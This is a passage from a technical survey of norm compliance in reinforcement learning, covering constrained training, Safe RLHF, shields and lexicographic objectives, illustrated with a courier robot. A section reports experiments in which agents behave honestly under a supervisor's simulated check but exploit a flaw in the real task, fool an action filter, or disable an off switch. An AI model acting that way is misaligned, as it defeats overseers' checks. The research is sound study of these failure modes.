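If the robot must use the same policy in every round and d is 2, the best policy within the limit is E (9.5 points, two violations), but no penalty weight makes the robot choose it. The Lagrangian update from the worked example doesn't find E either, because the robot still picks the best policy for each λ and would keep switching between C and D around λ = 1. The designer needs another algorithm to find E.

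Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a smooth version of the same problem: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. Every fixed penalty sends x to one end of the range, where sin x is either above the limit or far below it. They found the solution in between with a Lagrangian method, provided they damped the multiplier's updates strongly enough.

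### Can one reward express a limit?

Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Constrained problems look like a counterexample, and Szepesvári presents them as one, at least to the reading that one reward function is enough for any problem. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a related case against Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had set aside problems with several objectives as special cases. Two proofs also count against the hypothesis. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can't reproduce the ranking of policies that a constraint implies, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward based on the current state and action.

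*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a suitable reward exists exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and constrained goals can break two of those four.

A limit can violate independence, which says that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when a coin toss might replace both with the same third option. Under a limit of 0.5, the courier's designer prefers B to C, because C exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin. It follows B on tails, and the designer chooses B or C for heads. With C on heads, the robot averages 7.5 points and 0.5 violations, which is within the limit and better than following B every time, so the designer now prefers C to B.

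The other is continuity, which requires that if the even mix is best, B second and C worst, some gamble between the mix and C is exactly as good as B. But the mix already uses the whole budget, so a gamble with any chance of C, however small, exceeds the limit.

Whether the reversal counts against the hypothesis or the goal depends on the norm. If each crossing endangers someone, the reversal is hard to defend, since tossing a coin first makes nobody safer on the rounds when the robot crosses. The designer should then doubt the limit on the average rather than the axiom. For a quota, such as a permitted number of noisy night deliveries, the reversal follows from how quotas work. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must exclude goals whose values are incomparable or have no common measure. Alcaraz's view that compliance is not a negotiable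 preference conflicts with that requirement.

*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* argues that no fixed reward can express a constrained problem, but that a two-player game can, with one player improving the policy while the other keeps changing the reward. Lagrangian training is a game of this kind, in which the second player chooses λ.

### What a limit on the average allows

A limit of 0.5 violations per round on average allows a robot to commit no violations for 99 rounds and then cross the zone 50 times in the hundredth. Weighting violations by severity doesn't solve this problem, because a rare grave violation can still produce the same average as frequent trivial ones.

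The agent can also offset violations in one situation by complying in another. Suppose half the courier's rounds are in offices, where a crossing gains 3 points, and half are in a hospital, where it gains 30. If at most one crossing is possible per round and the limit d is 0.5, the robot never crosses in the offices and always crosses in the hospital. It violates the norm where doing so gains the most reward, which may be where violations do the most harm. A separate limit for each building prevents this, but each limit needs its own multiplier and enough data to estimate the violation rate in that building.

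The extreme version of this approach sets a limit for every state and trains a neural network to predict each state's multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. The drawback is that training becomes less stable. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, and that the method using such a network was the most sensitive.

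A limit on every episode requires the agent to track how much of its violation budget remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that includes the remaining budget in the state and makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget. With a limit of two crossings per round, a courier trained this way would choose E, because the method rules out any chance of following D.

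This strictness has drawbacks. As with a gate, the robot has no reason to avoid further violations once it has broken the limit. And if every way of delivering parcels carries some risk of breaking the limit, the robot can comply only by standing still. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports that tracking the cost so far was not enough without an added penalty. In a grid world, the agent needed the penalty to perform well while staying within the limit, and in a highway simulation it was overcautious without it.

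A designer can instead limit violations in the worst rounds, for example by capping the average number in the worst 5%. For the robot with 50 crossings in one round out of a hundred, that average is 10. It is harder to estimate than an average over all rounds, because only one round in twenty counts towards it, and the worst outcomes may not occur in training at all.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply constrained reinforcement learning to a language model trained on human feedback. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% for annotators who gave one overall ranking. The team used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative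 for harmless ones.

Dai and colleagues wanted the cost to be at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and trained with a Lagrange multiplier. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, three answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.25, which satisfies a limit of zero.

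They began with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of training. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness (a lead of 200 points means winning about three comparisons in four). These figures reflect the whole procedure, including new prompts researchers wrote to provoke failures, not just the constraint.

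A narrower test compared the first round with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a better one may exist.

Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new algorithms converge to the best solution, for conversations of any length and without a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from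 Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter and requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including those used only to gather feedback. The courier in the worked example would fail this requirement immediately because it starts with policy D.

### The case for limits and a fixed penalty that works

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should not use fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is the extra training that tuning requires. In an experiment that required half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. Another is accountability. Lowering λ weakens a requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a limit has gone from 1% to 3%. They don't extend the argument to soft preferences, and they acknowledge that a model that meets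 a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend a fixed penalty, but apply it only to the excess over the limit:

maximise E[T] − λ × max(0, E[V] − d).

For the courier with d = 0.5, any λ above 3 makes the even mix the single best choice. Each extra crossing below the limit gains 3 points and incurs no penalty, while each one above it incurs a penalty larger than the gain. An ordinary penalty can't make the mix the single best choice because it increases at the same rate below and above the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism.

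Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess is at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. By this formula, keeping the courier within 0.1 of the limit would take a λ of 120, which is 40 times the threshold. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in their experiments instead. The penalty depends on an average, so the program must estimate that average to determine whether the penalty applies. In effect, the multiplier jumps between 0 and λ. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, but its harm classifier was also new, so the penalty may not be the reason. The guarantee covers only the average. Pandit and colleagues decided against a limit on every answer because training would then depend on the single worst violation, which they expect would make it brittle.

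### Limits and fixed weights in recent training

Group-based training, which is common for language models, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation. This can cancel λ, as it did for the courier with the broken lift. In *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 under this normalisation without making the model safer. Han solves this by normalising the reward and the violations separately before applying λ. Girgis and colleagues do the same, as does *SafeDojo* (2026) for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Under a limit, λ doesn't have to measure how bad a violation is, because training adjusts it until the agent complies.

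Han trained a small model that answers requests combining text and images. One limit applied to how often it helped with harmful requests, and another, of 10%, to how often it refused harmless ones. One set of runs compared limits with fixed weights:

| Training | Harmful help on new prompts |
|---|---|
| No limit | 12.2% |
| Limit of 20% | 12.0% |
| Limit of 10% | 7.6% |
| Limit of 5% | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 8.1% |
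| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 12.0% |

The 20% limit made no difference because the model soon met it and the multiplier λ returned to zero. The fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the 10% limit, but Han found that weight from the peak of λ in the constrained run. Using the value at which λ settled, 1.42, as a fixed weight did not help. Each row is a single run, and results varied between runs. Over three runs, the 10% limit reduced harmful help by 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 percentage points.

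A limit is also only as accurate as the measurement behind it. If the norm signal overstates the violation rate by b, a limit of d steers training towards a true rate of d − b. Han's second scoring model reported refusals for 18% of harmless requests when the true rate was 2%. Meeting a limit of 10% would have required a negative true refusal rate, so the multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing anything. The rate of harmful help was 7.6%, compared with 8.9% without limits. After Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers, harmful help fell to 4.8%, while refusals of harmless requests were 4.0%, compared with 1.3% without limits.

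Fixed weights are even harder to choose when there are many limits. *CAPO* (2026) optimises the instructions given to language-model agents, with limits covering tool use, answer length, safety and escalation to a human. Changing the weights often replaced one violation with another, because the limit that mattered most changed during the search.

The driving experiments by Girgis and colleagues compare a limit with both a sum and a product. They used NAVSIM, whose score multiplies several gates by a weighted average, and trained a model that had first learned to imitate human drivers. The constrained versions allowed at most 1% of drives to involve an at-fault collision, leave the drivable area or go in the wrong direction. On real scenes from the harder test set, the results were:

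| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Product (the score itself as reward) | 0.612 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Sum with the better fixed weights | 0.623 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Limits | 0.774 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Training on the score itself produced a lower score than training with limits. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gates, which reduce the reward to zero after any violation and leave the car little to learn from. The car trained with limits made somewhat less progress but complied far better. The researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights, so the weighted sum might do better with more tuning.

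However, the limits were only targets, and the car exceeded all of them. With each limit at 1%, it left the drivable area in 7.2% of these scenes, caused a collision in 4.3% and drove in the wrong direction in 1.1%. In a second stage with synthetic scenes, where the car had to recover from unusual positions, it left the drivable area in 17% of scenes.

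## Shielding: taking forbidden actions away

A shield is a component outside the agent that checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces the forbidden ones, both during training and afterwards. A constraint steers training towards compliance, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking any particular action.

### How a shield is built

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. After each change, the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds. Building the shield takes four steps:

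1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, and a program translates it into an automaton that enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment. For the tank, the model says that 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open and up to 1 litre a second flows out. It leaves out energy use and probabilities, but it has to allow for everything that can really happen.
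3. The program treats the rule and the model as a game against an environment that makes the worst move the model allows. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever.
4. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

The game makes the shield account for an action's later effects. An open valve stays open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the shield checked only the current water level, it would act too late.

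The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. A shield that acts afterwards also works with an agent that has finished training. The agent can rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The shielded agents never broke the rules, did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top reward, but a shielded agent did.

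The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model assumes. If something happens that the model rules out, such as a burst pipe that empties the tank faster than 1 litre a second, the game counts as won whatever the agent does next, so the shield lets every action through.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically generates the model for a family of grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. The software can generate the model because the simulator already contains the world's rules. For a building full of people, someone has to write the model or learn it from data.

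### The courier behind a shield

A shield that blocks crossings of the occupied zone removes policies C and D. The robot can then either stand still for 0 points or take the long way round for 6, so it takes the long way. If the parcels become ten times as valuable, the long way earns 60 and the robot still takes it. The shield acts like an infinite penalty on violations, because no task return is large enough to make the robot cross.

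The shield also helps if the robot sometimes takes a wrong turn on the long route. It corrects the mistake and sends the robot back, so the robot doesn't have to stand still to comply, as it did under a large penalty or a limit of zero. But the shield can only correct the robot's choices, not a wheel slip. If a slip could carry the robot into the zone, the shield has to forbid every move that might end in one, which may leave only standing still.

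### Shields for risky environments

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the worst case with probabilities. For each action a, a program called a model checker computes v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If v* is the lowest of these values among the available actions, the shield permits a when

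δ × v(a) ≤ v*.

The designer sets δ between 0, which permits every action, and 1, which permits only the safest. If the courier's safest move carries a 2% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield permits moves with a risk of up to 4%.

Comparing each action with the safest one ensures that at least one action always passes, whereas a fixed limit of 1% would block every move in this example. But the relative test allows more risk as the situation gets worse. If the safest move carries a 40% risk, the same shield permits moves with a risk of up to 80%. Also, v(a) is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability.

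They tested the method on Pac-Man, with a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. The shield looked ten steps ahead. These are the shares of games won during 300 training games:

| Maze | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% |

Ten steps were too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

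When the agent stops making progress, the method lowers δ until progress resumes. This is sensible for getting a stuck robot moving but questionable for enforcing a norm, because the robot may take more risks precisely when compliance interferes with its task.

Other versions relax different assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) adjusts the agent's action probabilities instead of rejecting actions, an approach that suits noisy sensors. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model the shield needs.

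### When every action breaks the rule

Suppose people walk into the zone while the courier robot is halfway across. Every action, including waiting, now breaks the rule. An exact shield has no safe action to allow, because the robot is outside the winning region. A probabilistic shield assigns every action a risk of 100%, so it allows them all and gives the robot no guidance.

For a safety rule, the shield usually prevents the situation from arising. It could keep the robot out of the zone even when the zone is empty, in case someone arrives. Norms often also include an obligation that applies after a violation, such as leaving by the nearest exit. A shield built only from the original prohibition can't represent this contrary-to-duty obligation.

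In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that temporal logic can't contain an "ought" operator that is true exactly when the agent complies. If the agent meets an obligation, "this is obligatory" would have to be true of its behaviour. The negation, "this is not obligatory", is a permission, and since nobody can violate a permission, it would have to be true as well, which is a contradiction.

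But temporal logic can describe behaviour that breaks no norms. Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that goes through every combination of state labels, uses a theorem prover to find the ones that violate a norm, and forbids them. Exceptions and conflicts between ranked norms cause no difficulty because the prover has already resolved them.

Norms about actions are harder to handle because the labels describe only states. In the merchant game from the penalty experiments, one norm forbids a merchant who already has wood from felling another tree. The algorithm turns this into a ban on being next to a tree at one step and next to wood at the following step. This ban would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood was already lying.

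Contrary-to-duty obligations defeat the approach. There are two ways to define compliance, and each makes one of the two norms redundant:

- Full compliance means meeting every norm. The agent then never breaks the main norm, so the backup norm never applies, and deleting it changes nothing.
- Weak compliance excuses a violation if the agent meets the backup norm. Deleting the main norm then changes nothing, except in special cases.

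The "pacifist" merchant, which must avoid dangerous areas or else give up its goods, shows the problem. Under full compliance, it can never leave home, because it can't avoid the first dangerous area. Under weak compliance, its best route goes through a second dangerous area it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues worked out these routes by hand because the shielding software was still in development, so the routes show what the formulas allow rather than what a trained agent did.

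### The normative supervisor

The same researchers had already built an alternative, the normative supervisor, which uses defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that a rule holds unless an exception or a higher-ranked rule defeats it. At each step, a theorem prover determines which actions comply with the norms, and the supervisor removes the others. If no action complies, it selects what Neufeld calls the "lesser evil". The courier stranded among people would head for the exit, because waiting would break the backup norm as well.

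The supervisor handled the pacifist merchant correctly. The merchant gave up its goods in the area it had to enter and stayed out of the other area. The designer can also change the norms without retraining the agent. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) also uses a newer supervisor as the basis for explaining the agent's behaviour.

The supervisor checks only the next action. It would let the courier enter an empty zone just as people were approaching, because entering an empty zone breaks no norm. A shield would detect this problem in advance if its model included people arriving. The supervisor also has to run a theorem prover at every step, which takes time.

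### Planning a correction

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, present policy fixing, a method that produces an emergency plan for the agent's next several actions. The plan avoids violations if possible and otherwise minimises their total penalty. The method uses answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and penalties and a solver searches for the solution that satisfies the rules with the lowest total penalty. Adam and Eiter designed policy fixing for norms that appear after training, when learning a new policy would take too long.

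The stranded courier example shows why it matters to look several steps ahead. Suppose the courier can back out of the zone in one step or carry on across it in three. Both first moves break the same norm, so a one-step check can't distinguish them. Planning the full route reveals that backing out involves one violation and carrying on involves three.

Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, apply logic-based planning to agents that use deep neural networks, so that designers can teach them norms on the fly and adapt an existing policy. Planning again needs a model that predicts what actions lead to, as the comparison shows:

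| Method | What it has to know | If every action is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shield | everything that might happen after each action | no safe action to offer |
| Probabilistic shield | how likely each outcome is | permits the least risky actions, or all of them if violation is certain |
| Normative supervisor | the current state and which norms each action would break | picks the lesser evil for the next step |
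| Policy fixing | the results of actions over several steps and the cost of each violation | picks the plan with the lowest total cost |

### What a shielded agent learns

A shield leaves the task reward as it was. Crossing the zone would still earn the courier 9 points instead of 6, and whether the robot learns to avoid crossing depends on how its algorithm credits a blocked attempt. Suppose each round involves one choice, between the long way and a single crossing, and the shield replaces every crossing with the long way:

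| What the algorithm does after a blocked attempt | Learned value of trying to cross | Learned value of the long way | If someone removes the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits only the action carried out | whatever it was before | 6 | crosses if the old value was above 6 |
| Credits the attempt with the reward that followed | 6 | 6 | may do either |
| Gives the attempt a punishment of −k | −k | 6 | takes the long way at first |

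Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on under both of the last two options. If a blocked attempt earns the normal reward, the agent has no reason to stop trying. Punishing attempts discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains none. It can also interfere with the task. In one of their grid worlds, only a shielded agent without punishments found the best path.

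Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the general case in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose. They find that the learning rule determines how the agent responds:

- Q-learning updates its values using the best next action, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. The agent learns as if nobody interfered.
- Sarsa, a related method, updates its values using an actual next action. If that is the action the agent chose, it also ignores interference. If it is the action carried out, the agent anticipates interference at later steps but not at the current one.
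- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they take all interference into account.

Langlois and Everitt prove that an agent using one of the methods that ignore interference learns the best policy for a world without a supervisor, provided it keeps experiencing every action in every state. A permanent shield violates that condition. If the agent stores a separate value for each action, it never updates the value of an action that the shield always blocks, so that value stays at its initial guess.

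Their main experiment shows how differently the agents can behave. An agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. Both contain a flaw that the agent can exploit for an extra point, so the real task pays 2 points for honest work and 3 for exploiting the flaw, while the simulated task pays 0 and 1. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3 points. In each of 100 runs, the algorithms learned the same policies:

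| Algorithm | What the agent learns to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with the chosen action | picks the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | −3 |
| Sarsa with the action carried out | picks the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task | 3 |

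Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best to have, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious. A log of the actions a shield blocks could reveal the flaw in the same way. An agent that takes the shield into account may instead look for situations where the shield is less strict. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained action filter.

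Ignoring interference can also be a disadvantage. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

### Taking the shield off

An agent that has relied on a shield may behave badly without it. While the shield is on, any punishment for blocked attempts makes the courier prefer the long way, however valuable the parcels are, because trying to cross gains nothing. Without the shield, crossing earns 3 extra points. If the courier keeps learning from the task reward, it will start crossing unless the crossing itself carries an ordinary penalty of more than 3 points.

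Another option is to train the agent on the corrections. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) pairs a learned controller with a safe backup that overrides it when necessary. The learned controller then imitates the overrides until they become rare. The repair is sometimes incomplete. Imitation also leaves the task reward unchanged, so later reinforcement learning could undo the repair.

Neufeld concludes that filtering actions and training with norm penalties work best together. Training lets the agent take the norms into account when planning, and the filter blocks the violations that remain. In Pac-Man, for example, the filter nearly eliminated ghost-eating.

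A newer experiment also suggests that norms should play a part in training. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares building norms into a policy with enforcing them while the agent runs. Eight agents shared a corridor one unit wide. Building in a lane-keeping norm raised compliance from 0.55 to 0.96, and the agents got more done than under run-time enforcement at equal compliance. Run-time enforcement was slightly better at keeping agents away from the walls, though neither method was good at this in such a narrow space.

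## Lexicographic objectives: norms first, task second

A lexicographic objective ranks norm compliance above the task. The agent first looks for the policies with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest task return among them. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter used only when the first letters match. Unlike a shield, which enforces a norm by removing actions, a lexicographic objective leaves every action available.

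In the courier example, standing still (A) and taking the long way round (B) tie at zero violations, and B earns more, so the robot takes the long way. The first stage eliminates policies C and D regardless of what they would earn, so B remains the best choice even when the parcels become ten times as valuable.

Like policy fixing, a ranking also gives guidance when every action breaks a norm, because some policies still lead to fewer violations than others.

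### A one per cent risk

Suppose the long way now carries a 1% chance of a violation that the robot can't prevent, because people sometimes spill out of the zone into the corridor. B then averages 0.01 violations per round, and A still has none. Under a strict ranking, the robot follows A and never leaves. It gives up 6 points a round to avoid one violation in a hundred rounds, or 600 points for each violation avoided. With an additive penalty, it would follow B for any λ between about 3 and 600.

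Allowing some slack fixes this. If the robot may consider every policy within 0.05 violations of the minimum, B qualifies but C and D do not, so the robot delivers its parcels again.

Slack works like a budget that starts from the best achievable result instead of zero. In a building so crowded that even the most careful policy averages 0.3 violations, no policy meets a budget of 0.05, but a slack of 0.05 allows 0.35. So the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how safe the robot can be. Slack has the same weakness as a budget, which is that the agent uses all the violations it is allowed. A robot allowed to pick a policy at random each round would cross the zone in about 4% of rounds, raising its average to 0.05 violations.

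### Filtering actions in each state

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early learning algorithm for ranked goals in 1998. Later researchers call it thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each goal and chooses an action by elimination:

1. It starts with all the actions available in the current state.
2. It keeps those whose value for the top goal reaches a threshold. If none does, it keeps only the best.
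3. It repeats this with the next goal, using only the actions that remain.
4. The last goal has no threshold and decides among the survivors.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to illustrate the difference between thresholds and slack. A threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. Alcaraz considers thresholds for norms controversial because their values may be somewhat arbitrary. A strict ranking doesn't need a threshold because it uses only the labels that identify violations.

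Thresholds break the Bellman equation, so the method lacks the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning, and it fails in several known ways.

One failure occurs because a Q-value estimates only future violations. Suppose the courier may cross the zone at most once per round. After the first crossing, the robot predicts one violation if it crosses again, which meets the threshold, so it crosses a second time. To avoid this, the robot's state has to include its past violations.

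Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The top goal is to reach an exit, which gives a reward only on arrival, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, every action before the last has a value below the full reward. If the threshold equals that reward, the agent considers only the exit and walks over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action from which the exit remains reachable meets the threshold, so the agent never has to exit.

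Chance causes a third problem, which Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, study in a game called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. It should succeed at least 88% of the time and, subject to that, take as little time as possible:

| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
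|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The best policy flies out directly and returns indirectly, with 90% success and an average time of 14.5. But from planet B, the direct return succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent plans to return directly. It must then fly out indirectly, because two direct flights succeed just 81% of the time. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9.

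The right choice at planet B depends on the risk of the outward flight, which is already over when the agent gets there. Adding past rewards to the state doesn't help, since the agent has received no reward for success by then, whichever way it came. Ding and colleagues explain that the agent would have to weigh all the journeys it might have made, which standard Q-learning doesn't do.

They also emphasise the effect of noisy estimates. If the agent estimates a 90% chance of success as 87%, the correct action falls below the threshold, and the agent may switch to one with completely different results. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error can only make the agent choose an action of nearly equal value.

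Q-values also pose a problem for a designer who wants each episode to respect the norm, because they store averages and so can't distinguish one violation in every round from two in every second round. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a simple test in which all but one of the runs with learning rates up to 0.7 settled on the wrong action.

Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. Their algorithm improves the most important goal still below its threshold, and turns each adjustment away from directions that would harm a more important goal. They tested it in two mazes of the kinds on which the thresholded method fails. Training produced policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 7 of 10 runs in one maze and 4 of 10 in the other.

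### Algorithms that converge

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two families of algorithms with proofs of convergence.

The first algorithm extends Q-learning. In each state, the agent keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best value for the top goal, then filters those actions by the next goal. Learned values almost never tie exactly, so without a tolerance the lower goals would have almost no influence. The algorithm converges to a policy that is best under the strict ranking if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions. A designer usually can't know that gap in advance.

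For a larger τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the final policy falls short on the top goal by at most τ/(1 − γ). The tolerance applies at every step, so the shortfall can accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 could permit up to 5 extra discounted violations. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly warns that a threshold applied in each state suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections.

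The second family adjusts the policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. It optimises the top goal, records the level reached, and then optimises the next goal while keeping the first within τ of that level. The algorithm trains on all the goals at once, with slower learning rates for the lower-priority ones, rather than waiting for each stage to finish. This resembles constrained training, except that the limit is determined during training. The guarantees cover the final policy, not the agent's behaviour during training.

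Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, in each case giving the safety rule priority over the task:

- In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, the ranked version of Q-learning learned to stay mostly in the safe region and earned about as much as agents without a safety rule.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on a tenth of steps, ranked Q-learning was the safest method but earned no reward at all. The two direct methods were less safe but earned the most.
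- At a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a car acting at random. The ranked methods nevertheless got better at reaching the destination.

The grid result looks like the case of the courier that never leaves. Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, since the agent still makes progress on its second goal when the first is too hard. That description is reasonable when violations are unavoidable. But if the agent hasn't learned to avoid them, it gets better at a task it shouldn't perform yet.

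Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the first family to Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts. A theorem prover counted violations during training. In a miniature maze, averages over five trained agents of each kind were:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Table of Q-values, score only | 81.8% | 586 |
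| Neural network, score only | 94.5% | 993 |
| Table of Q-values, norm first | 95.5% | 37 |
| Neural network, norm first | 95.0% | 1 |

The norm didn't reduce the number of wins, because an agent that avoids ghosts is also less likely to be caught by one. In a full-sized maze, though, the norm-first network won only 3% of games and ate 1,188 ghosts, slightly more than the score-only network's 1,080. The score-only network won just 17% of games, so putting the norm first was not the only problem. Schiehl suspects that the network's design and settings contributed to the poor results.

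Schiehl also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation. If Pac-Man could not avoid eating a ghost, it had to eat the orange one and not the blue one. When the game forced a choice, the agent always ate the orange ghost. When the agent could stand still, it did so and lost the game without eating either ghost.

### When large weights reproduce a ranking

A ranking needs special algorithms, whereas penalties work with standard ones, so designers would like to replace the first with the second. A theorem that Sherali and Soyster published in 1983 describes when they can. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, state it as follows. Let x₀ be an option's score on the least important goal and x_k its score on the most important. If an option is best under the ranking, there is a number b₀ such that for every b ≥ b₀ the same option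 maximises

x₀ + b·x₁ + b²·x₂ + … + bᵏ·x_k.

With only the task and one norm, b is the penalty weight λ. When the long way is safe, the courier's ranking selects B, as does any λ above 3. When the long way carries a 1% risk, the ranking selects A, and λ has to exceed 600 to select A as well. As with any additive penalty, both thresholds rise in proportion to the value of the parcels.

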